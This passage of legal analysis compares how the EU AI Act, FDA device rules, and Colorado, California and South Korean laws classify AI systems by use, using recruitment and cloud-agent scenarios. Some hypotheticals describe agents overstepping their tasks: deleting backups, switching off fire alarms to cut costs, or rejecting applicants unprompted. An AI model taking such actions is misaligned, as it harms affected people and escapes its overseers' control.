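General-purpose products are hard to classify this way because their providers often avoid naming a purpose. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission says it will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly useful and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

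An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including instructions, contracts and technical documents.

Suppose the software company advertises the agent in Deployment B as an assistant for all office tasks. The company's website shows the agent sorting CVs, but its terms of service prohibit using it for recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the agent would be high-risk. If the company removed the demonstration, described a narrower set of tasks and excluded recruitment and the other listed uses in all its materials, the agent might no longer be high-risk, even though its capabilities would be the same.

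Smith (2026) argues in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the passage changes the assumptions some people have made about general-purpose assistants. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to start by asking what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unclear whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by how it describes the agent, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it.

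Paragraph 12 may be open to challenge in court. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its materials, and foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. But paragraph 12 infers a purpose partly from what the provider failed to exclude and from what customers might foreseeably do. A provider could object that failing to exclude a use is not the same as specifying it. The Commission could answer that a company advertising an assistant for every office task has specified recruitment, because recruitment is an office task. That answer is more convincing when the provider advertises sweeping uses than when it says very little.

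The dispute affects who has to comply. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the provider of a general-purpose agent has the high-risk duties when an employee uses the agent to filter job applications. This follows if paragraph 12 applies. But if the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, it can argue that the employer changed the purpose and became the provider.

### Human review and linked agents

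Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. If the employer in Deployment B approves every refusal, the agent has less autonomy, but its purpose is still recruitment. The Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants and labels them a high or low fit. Recruiters may override it, but it is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

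This rule makes sense because human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems. Without the rule, a provider could escape all the duties by promising to meet that one. Human involvement can still be evidence that a system does only clerical or preparatory work.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. Suppose the software company sold Deployment B as four agents: one acknowledges applications, one organises CVs in a database, one ranks applicants and one schedules interviews. The Commission would exempt all but the ranking agent if they were separate products, but because they are linked to fill a vacancy, all four form one high-risk system.

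The draft is less clear about agents that are linked but do not influence a decision. Paragraph 76 lets a procedural function remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of a case. Paragraph 90 withholds the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning influence. Read literally, paragraph 90 could make an interview scheduler high-risk because it works alongside other agents, even if a person ranks all the applicants. Paragraph 76 fits the Act better because the Act's exceptions depend on influence over decisions, but the final guidelines need to reconcile the two paragraphs.

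### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act sets out four conditions for this exemption, and meeting one can be enough. The examples here come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
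| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the person assessing them |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
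| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rules out any separate assessment of whether a system is dangerous, so a provider that meets none of the conditions cannot avoid the classification by showing that its product is harmless in practice.

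Small differences in design can determine whether a deployment is high-risk. The Commission would exempt software that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the software itself sets the qualifications, it is high-risk, because they affect who can get the job.

None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting which people will do a job well is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

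The rule applies when the system profiles anyone, not only the people whose applications it handles. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns, which could satisfy condition (c). But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters conducting the interviews, so it profiles them and the exception does not apply.

In recruitment, mostly clerical software qualifies for the exceptions under the profiling rule, because employers usually want help judging people. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include confirming an applicant's professional licence in an official register and scheduling interviews.

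Conditions (b) and (c) will also be hard for agents to meet, since both require a person to have finished the work or the assessment first. Autonomy can therefore make it harder for a system with a listed use to qualify for an exception, but it cannot make a system high-risk if its use is not on the list.

### What to document and register

A provider that relies on an exception must write down its assessment before releasing the system and give it to the authorities on request. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and the listed use it falls under, and explain which exception applies, why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone.

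The provider also has to register the system in an EU database. The original form, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the EU countries where the system was available. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but deleted both items. Someone who looks up an exempt CV tool will see which exception the provider relied on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

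Authorities can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, high-risk systems must be registered in the EU database, except those in critical infrastructure, which go in national registers.

A provider whose system falls outside Annex III does not have to file an assessment or register the system under these rules. The authorities therefore have a list of the recruitment tools whose providers claim an exception, but no equivalent list of the agents that were never within the Annex. If a provider wrongly decides that its system has no listed use, the authorities cannot find the mistake by checking the database.

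### Four deployments classified

These classifications are based on the amended Act and the Commission's draft. They assume that each provider describes its product accurately and does not market it for other purposes.

| Deployment | Listed use | Exception | Likely class | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising job applications for recruiters | Recruitment: analysing applications | Possibly (a) or (d), if the summary is purely descriptive | Not high-risk if purely descriptive; high-risk if it comments on suitability | Whether choosing what to leave out counts as evaluation |
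| Ranking applicants in one pass, with no tools | Recruitment: filtering and evaluating | None; the system profiles applicants | High-risk | Very little |
| Deployment B, the agent that fills a vacancy | Recruitment: most of the process | None; the linked tasks form one system | High-risk | Very little, if the provider sells it for recruitment |
| An agent with administrator rights that cuts a retailer's cloud bill | None | Not needed | Not high-risk | Different users, wider marketing or safety effects could change the answer |

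If the software company sold a version of Deployment A to recruiters, that version would be the hardest case to classify, because none of the Commission's recruitment examples covers a summariser. The Commission would exempt software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, and it suggests that a tool that displays an unaltered employment history may be outside the listed use. It would not exempt software that produces competence profiles on which shortlisting depends.

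A 200-word summary falls between these examples. The model has to leave out most of a four-page CV, and a recruiter who reads only the summary won't see the rest. If the summary follows a fixed template, such as degrees, employers and dates, the provider has a reasonable case for an exception. Selecting the experience most relevant to the vacancy, however, already requires a judgment about what matters. A sentence such as "strong candidate for a senior role" would almost certainly make the product high-risk.

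A summary that the provider intended to be neutral can still lose an applicant the job if it changes five years of experience to two. The Commission's draft focuses on a system's intended task, not its error rate. But a preparatory task must have very little possible impact on the assessment that follows, and a provider will find it hard to argue that it does if recruiters routinely stop reading the original CVs.

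It is unclear whether paragraph 12 applies to the original Deployment A, which is sold for any kind of document. The paragraph refers to systems presented as useful across many "contexts and functions", but Deployment A has many contexts and only one function. The provider could reduce this uncertainty by excluding recruitment and other listed uses throughout its materials.

Ranking is much easier to classify. The tool compares each CV with the job description once, scores it and returns an ordered list. Scoring people's suitability is both a listed use and profiling, so no exception applies, even though the tool sends no emails, changes no records and produces a list that a recruiter can ignore.

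Deployment B is high-risk for the same reason, and it also performs other listed tasks. It may advertise the post, filter applications and check applicants' backgrounds. The Commission gives background checks as a separate example of a high-risk use. The scheduling and routine emails would be exempt in separate products, but here they become part of the high-risk system.

The cloud agent has far wider technical powers. The retailer rents servers and storage from a cloud company and tells the agent to reduce the monthly bill. With administrator rights, the agent can shut down servers, delete backups and change user accounts, perhaps for weeks without asking anyone. The closest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, but it covers only safety components used in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission adds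 that the user must be an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical, which would exclude an ordinary retailer.

The answer is less certain if a cloud company with critical status runs the agent in its own data centres. Under the draft guidelines, a safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and software that optimises cost or performance does not qualify. The Commission gives a system that controls the fire alarms as its example of a high-risk system in a cloud computing centre. But under the amended law, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its purpose is optimisation. That could include an agent able to switch off the fire alarms to save money. The law prevails over the guidelines, so the Commission will need to address this case in the final version.

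How an agent is marketed could change its classification, even for the retailer. If the retailer bought a general office agent advertised for any task, paragraph 12 could make the product high-risk because other customers might use it for recruitment. A specialised cloud-cost agent with the same permissions would not be high-risk.

### Field of use and autonomy

The ranking tool is in the Act's strictest class short of a ban and the cloud agent is not, even though the ranking tool takes one step and has no tools, while the agent may take hundreds of steps and permanently delete data. The test for that class does not include the agent's permissions or the number of actions it can take between human decisions.

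The list may still be well designed. The high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant may lose a livelihood, did not choose the software and often cannot find out what went wrong. The retailer, by contrast, chose its agent, can restrict the agent's permissions and bears much of the loss if a backup disappears. The European Commission justifies the recruitment entry partly by the imbalance of power between employers and applicants. Autonomy is a poor measure of that imbalance, since a simple tool that ranks 10,000 people can discriminate against more people than an agent that fills one post.

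The defence is weaker when an agent's mistakes affect people outside the company. The retailer's servers may hold customers' addresses and payment records, which the agent could accidentally delete or make public. Like the applicants ranked by the tool, those customers did not choose to have AI used. Other laws, such as the GDPR, may apply to the accident, but Article 6 does not require anyone to examine the agent's permissions beforehand.

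### Arguments for and against the list

A closed list gives companies legal certainty. The developer of a ranking tool can check whether its use is listed in Annex III before spending money on the product, and the classification is meant to be the same in every EU country. A rule based on autonomy would require agreement on how to measure autonomy, and a provider might have to reclassify its product whenever a customer switched off an approval step.

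The European Commission also defends the list as proportionate. The list covers specific uses rather than whole areas, so most AI systems in employment or education are not subject to the regulatory burden. The exceptions reduce that burden further.

Paragraph 12 weakens the first of these advantages because it makes classification depend on whether a company's sales materials are consistent, which an authority may judge differently from the company. The paragraph may also be too broad. A small business that sells a general writing assistant might have to meet the high-risk duties because the assistant could also score exams or evaluate job applicants. To avoid this, the business would have to identify every listed use and exclude each one consistently. A cautious company might also prohibit useful applications that are not high-risk.

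If the rule instead relied entirely on the provider's own description, a company could avoid the recruitment rules by selling an agent to personnel departments but calling it a general assistant. A narrower version of paragraph 12 could apply only where the provider promotes a listed use or knows that many customers rely on the system for one. This would still cover the agent whose website shows it sorting CVs, but not a writing assistant that nobody sells for exams. Authorities would then need evidence of how customers actually use the system, which is harder to obtain than marketing material.

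Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues more broadly in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, partly because they put systems into fixed categories without assessing the risk case by case. Software that ranks six applicants for a Saturday job at a bakery is in the same class as software that screens 60,000 people for a multinational. The Commission's narrow reading of the exceptions supports this criticism, because under that reading neither provider can argue that the actual risk is low.

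*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly traces the categories to an abstract assessment of risk by the legislators and the Commission. But it points out that providers and deployers must still assess risks when they comply, and that the requirements vary with a system's purpose and the specific risks it poses. This partly answers Ebers, because the bakery's software may need less elaborate safeguards than the multinational's. It doesn't help with the cloud agent, because the provider of a system outside the list never reaches the stage where it has to assess specific risks.

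Assessing every system individually would also have drawbacks. Someone would have to decide how much risk was too much, and the provider, who knows the product best, has an incentive to find very little risk. Two companies with similar products could reach different answers, and an applicant could not easily tell which rules protected them. A compromise would be to keep the list but add a check for systems outside it that can, without approval, take irreversible actions affecting other people.

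The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add, change or remove uses without a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council can block a change. A new use must pose at least as great a risk as those already listed. When it assesses that risk, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome (Article 7). These factors could support adding a new use for agents in recruitment or critical infrastructure.

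However, the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. Running an ordinary company's computer systems is not one of them, so the Commission could not use this power to cover the retailer's cloud agent, however autonomous such agents become. Covering it would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. They could add a ninth area or, as they did for sexual deepfakes, write a rule that depends on what a system can foreseeably do and which safeguards it has.

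## Classifying by use in medical device, employment and other laws

Several jurisdictions, including the EU, classify software by its use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on software's intended use to decide whether it is a medical device. Colorado and South Korea have laws on AI that affects important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. These laws differ in how they treat a product whose maker names no particular use.

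### How the FDA establishes intent

Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the US definition of a medical device, which covers anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention.

The FDA can judge for itself what use a company intends for its product. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a regulation on intended use, it can infer intent from labels, advertisements, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the way the company distributes it. A use that the company never advertises can also count if the company knows about it. If a company sells a wrist sensor as a sports gadget but its sales staff tell clinics that it detects irregular heartbeats, the FDA could treat the sensor as a medical device.

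Since 2021, the regulation has provided that the FDA will not conclude that the maker of a legally marketed device intends a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way. This protects off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the FDA has not approved. US law leaves that choice to the doctor, although the maker generally may not promote the unapproved use.

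Off-label use depends on a licensed professional who knows the patient and is accountable for the decision. Often no such professional is involved when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain. The 2021 limit would not obviously protect the chatbot's maker, because the patient is not a health professional and the chatbot is not a device already legally on the market. In principle, the FDA could therefore treat the maker's knowledge that many people ask for diagnoses as evidence of intent. The maker could reply that people ask search engines the same questions.

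### Software that a clinician can check

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the four criteria in the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

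- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

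To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for a particular patient. The agency also considers how automated the software and how urgent the decision is, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), especially when they have little time.

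Urgency can change the classification even if the software otherwise works the same way. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

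The January guidance also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) still concludes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

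General-purpose models make it harder to explain the basis for a recommendation. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that these models lack, by default, three things that a system built for one task has: a clear target for testing, a known range of inputs and correct answers to compare with its output.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects software makers to give doctors. In the example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because its maker does not adequately tell doctors which information the software considers, how independent the test data was or which factors drove the recommendation. A company that builds on another developer's general-purpose model may not know what was in the training data,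 but it can test its finished product on the one medical task the product is sold for.

### One model in three medical products

Suppose that three companies build medical or general products on one model.

The first company sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims, so its product is the least likely of the three to be a device, although the company's knowledge of how people use it could count against it. If the company advertised the chatbot as a way to identify a rash, the FDA would have direct evidence that it intended a medical use. The exemption for decision support would not apply, because it covers only software for health professionals. A user's photograph of the rash would also count as a medical image once the software analysed it for a medical purpose, even if the user took it for another reason. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk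 software for patients.

The second company sells hospitals a summariser of patient notes. The FDA lists patient summaries as an example of exempt software, if they meet all four criteria. A summary that repeats a single blood pressure reading should be exempt. But if the software analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings in the same record and warns that the patient is deteriorating, it is a device, because it interprets a pattern and supports an urgent decision. Linking each statement in an ordinary summary to the original note would help the doctor check it.

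The third company sells an agent that reads the record, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. It would very probably be a device, since it replaces the professional's judgement. A version that offered a doctor several suitable tests to choose from could be exempt. If the agent prepared a single order for the doctor to approve, the exemption would depend on whether other tests were appropriate and whether the doctor had the time and information to check the order. A doctor who approves 50 orders at once, for example, is probably relying on the agent rather than checking each one.

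The FDA therefore takes some account of autonomy, which the EU's list of high-risk uses does not. It also classifies software by function, so one hospital product can contain both exempt functions and device functions. Classifying by function suits general-purpose models better than giving the whole product a single label. But a model that accepts any typed request has no fixed list of functions. A doctor can ask the summariser what is wrong with the patient, and unless the company blocks such questions, it may have trouble arguing that it intended the product only for summaries.

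### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It never took effect. President Trump criticised it in an executive order in December 2025, and xAI challenged it in court in April 2026 with the Justice Department's support (Holland & Knight, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

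The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

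A developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known risks and limitations, and the categories of training data as far as it knows them. It must also explain how to monitor the system and review its decisions. A deployer must notify people before using the system on them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and describe the system's role. The person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

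These rights would help the applicant whose five years of experience Deployment B recorded as two. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* proposed requiring employers to give specific reasons rather than merely cite their internal standards. If the employer cited her lack of experience, she could have the figure corrected but not her score, because the law excludes scores, opinions and predictions from the right to correction.

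She would probably have none of these rights if a recruiter rejected her after reading the same mistake in a summary from Deployment A, because the law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion makes the law clearer on summarisers than the EU's draft guidelines, but it leaves some harmful errors uncovered. A summary that described her as a weak candidate might still fall under the law, because it would contain an inference about her.

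Colorado also treats the tasks within Deployment B separately. It covers ranking and rejecting applicants, but routine scheduling and communicating decisions are not consequential decisions in themselves. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, linked recruitment tasks can all become part of one high-risk system.

### General-purpose tools in Colorado

The law has a separate exclusion for software that answers consumers' questions or generates content in ordinary language. It applies only if the software has a usage policy that prohibits using its output in consequential decisions and no one has marketed, configured or "intended" the software for such decisions.

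If an employer ignores the policy and asks a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer's own intention probably brings the chatbot under the law, because the exclusion refers to the intentions of "a person", not only the developer. Considering only the developer's intentions would let an employer benefit from a policy it had broken.

The employer would then have a deployer's duties, but the developer would have to supply documentation only if it had sold, marketed or configured the tool for such decisions. Deployers' duties thus depend on how they use the tool, and developers' largely on what they say about it and agree to. This division is sensible for a tool with many possible uses, but an employer may have to explain a decision without the information it needs from the developer.

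CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose tools do not trigger the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. This would make compliance easier for ordinary office assistants, but a recruiter with full authority might still accept every ranking without checking it.

### Proving that software influenced a decision

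In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two interpretations of "minimal factor". Under the stricter one, an output is minimal only if its effect is trivial. Under the other, it can be minimal if independent information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second for its interim draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

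The interim draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for unrelated reasons.

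That is true, but a rejected applicant has almost no way to prove what persuaded the recruiter, while the employer can keep records. The presumption puts the burden on the party with the evidence. The presumption fits Deployment B less well, because the agent rejects people by itself and no human decision-maker reviews its output. The statute should still apply, since the agent's output determines the outcome, but the final rules could say so.

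California's new rules, also effective on 1 January 2027, apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved in the decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision.

A tool that ranks applicants would therefore fall outside California's rules if a recruiter carefully reviewed its rankings, while Deployment B would fall within them if it rejected applicants on its own. This is close to a rule based on autonomy, and it gives employers a reason to keep people involved. But it also makes the classification depend on how thoroughly those people review the tool's output, which a regulator cannot determine by examining the product. The rules also exclude many small employers, because they apply only to businesses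 that meet the revenue or data thresholds in California's privacy law.

### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the law's separate tracks, including transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI and safety duties for frontier models. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, summarise high-impact AI as systems that are used in specific areas and may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists recruitment, loan screening, healthcare, energy, transport and public services among these areas.

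Companies that offer high-impact AI must explain its results and the main criteria behind them, create a plan to protect users, provide for human oversight and document their safety measures. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they must try to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

Deployment B would probably be high-impact because it evaluates job applicants. A general office agent is harder to classify. The definition depends on the area in which a system is used and does not mention autonomy, so an agent that only books travel would normally fall outside it, but the same agent might be covered if an employer used it to select staff.

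It is also less clear who would have the duties. The Korean law's "deployer" is a company that provides a product or service using another developer's AI. In Deployment B, that is the software company, not the employer. An employer that repurposes a general agent for its own hiring may therefore be outside the main group of regulated companies, even though it chose the high-impact use.

South Korea offers a way to settle doubtful cases in advance. Companies first assess their own systems and, if unsure, can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification, according to the law firm BKL. The ministry can consult an expert committee. Confirmation could save the maker of an agent from guessing, but it is only as reliable as the maker's description of the agent. If the maker later added recruitment tools, it would need to ask again.

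### How the tests compare

| Law | Maker's words or actual use | Whether autonomy matters | Who decides in doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Mainly the maker's claims and the product's design; known use can be evidence | Yes, for decision support: the software must not replace a professional's judgement | The maker first, then the FDA, subject to the courts |
| Colorado | Marketing and contracts for most developer duties; actual use for deployers | Not required, but independent human review can take a tool outside the law | The companies first, then the attorney general and the courts |
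| California | Actual use in a decision | Yes: the rules apply only without sufficient human involvement | The business first, then the state's regulators and the courts |
| South Korea | The area in which the system is used | Not part of the definition | The company first; the ministry on request |

A test based on how the maker describes a product can apply before anyone uses it, but makers of general-purpose products can describe them vaguely, as they can in the EU. A test based on actual use covers an employer that repurposes a chatbot, but often only after the employer has started using it that way.

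The laws also differ in how they treat a maker that knows customers are ignoring its stated limits. The FDA can treat this knowledge as evidence of intent. In Colorado, a developer's knowledge of a use triggers duties only if that use is consistent with the uses it intended and contracted for. A developer that prohibits using its agent for recruitment, but knows that thousands of employers do so anyway, may therefore have no documentation duties under Colorado's law. The FDA's approach suits general-purpose agents better here. It would need a clear limit, though, because every large developer knows that some customers break its rules.

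### Enforcement against chatbots

Neither Colorado's nor South Korea's categories have been tested much. Colorado's law is not yet in force, and Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In South Korea, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration.

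Authorities and courts have applied older laws to chatbots. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the design-defect claims, so the case did not depend on whether the company had sold it for mental health care. Neither the investigation nor the ruling was a final finding of liability, and Character.AI is a companion app rather than a general office assistant.

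Twelve state laws on companion chatbots all apply to systems that hold ongoing conversations with users, although their exact coverage varies (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Common duties include telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to signs of a crisis. Colorado's law also prohibits operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). A company can break that rule even if it doesn't sell its chatbot as a medical or legal product.

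## Assigning responsibility when the use changes

A provider classifies its system before selling it, but the use can change afterwards. Suppose the software company behind Deployments A and B also sells a general office agent with access to each customer's mailbox, calendar and files. For its first month at one employer, the agent drafts letters and books rooms. Then a recruiter asks it to pick the ten best applicants for a vacancy. The software has not changed, but it now performs a task on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

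The employer might also connect the agent to its applicant database, which would make such requests easier. An update to the underlying model can also change how a product is classified. If a new model started adding opinions on candidates to the summaries that Deployment A gives recruiters, the product would probably lose any exception from the high-risk class. An agent can also take on a sensitive task that nobody gave it. If a manager tells the office agent to clear a backlog of email that includes 80 job applications, the agent might send a rejection to every applicant without a degree.

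Article 25 of the Act deals with some of these changes by making another party the provider. It works best when a company deliberately alters a product, and is harder to apply when the change comes from one employee's request or from the agent's own choice of steps.

### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

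- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system outside the high-risk class, including a general-purpose system, in a way that makes the system high-risk.

An employer that renamed Deployment B and supplied it to its subsidiaries would become the provider under the branding rule. The European Commission notes that a contract can allocate the duties differently in that case.

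An employer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Few employers could do this for software they did not write. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027.

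Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that alters the model also becomes a model provider if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Giving the office agent a new tool would leave its model unchanged, but extensive further training might change the model enough to make the company a provider.

### What counts as a substantial modification

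To meet the definition in Article 3(23), a change must be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The Act lists promotion as a separate use, and the new data and video feature may change the software's accuracy and risks.

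Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they qualify. Under the definition, the answer for each depends heavily on what the provider originally assessed:

| Change | Why it might be substantial | What could make it routine |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | The software now judges people for jobs on which nobody tested it | The provider assessed it for a wide range of jobs |
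| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The provider planned the retraining and set limits on such shifts |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist, although the code and training data stay the same | The provider tested the range of settings it offers |
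| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Predictions may change considerably | The provider planned for a replacement, and the new model passes the same tests |

In the last case, the vendor remains the provider but may need to reassess its product. If the retailer makes a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider.

Providers can therefore choose how much to assess at the start. A broad assessment costs the provider more but leaves its customers freer to adapt the product, while a narrow one shifts the cost of later changes to whoever makes them. A provider should not be able to avoid this choice by writing that its agent "may use any tool", because it cannot have assessed the effect of tools it did not identify. Similarly, the Act's special rule for systems that keep learning after release exempts changes in performance only if the provider determined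 them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. But the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, does not require companies to repeat tests of anything the modification does not affect. It also lets them treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance. A retailer that adds video analysis would have to test the new feature and its influence on the rankings, but might be able to reuse earlier tests of how the software reads CVs.

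Schnurr wants the rule to exclude routine updates so that it does not deter companies from improving their products. The paper is part of a series from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input. Those companies would benefit from a narrow rule, but the concern is reasonable because an employer should not have to choose between keeping a biased ranking tool and paying for a full reassessment to fix it.

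### What the first provider owes the new one

Once another party becomes the provider, Article 25(2) ends the first provider's role for that specific system. The first provider must still cooperate closely with its successor. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the duties of a high-risk provider;
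- information about known limitations and ways the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the office agent, this might mean telling the employer that the agent often misreads dates in two-column CVs, and giving the employer a test account to check for such errors. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the amendment by the law firm Bristows, concludes that downstream providers have a clearer legal basis to ask for such help.

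Article 25(2) does not apply if the first provider "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A software company that rules out recruitment and other high-risk uses can therefore refuse to hand over its documents. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, and its only realistic choice would be to stop using the agent for recruitment. This is fair if the employer knew about the restriction, but if it carries on anyway, applicants face a system that nobody can assess properly.

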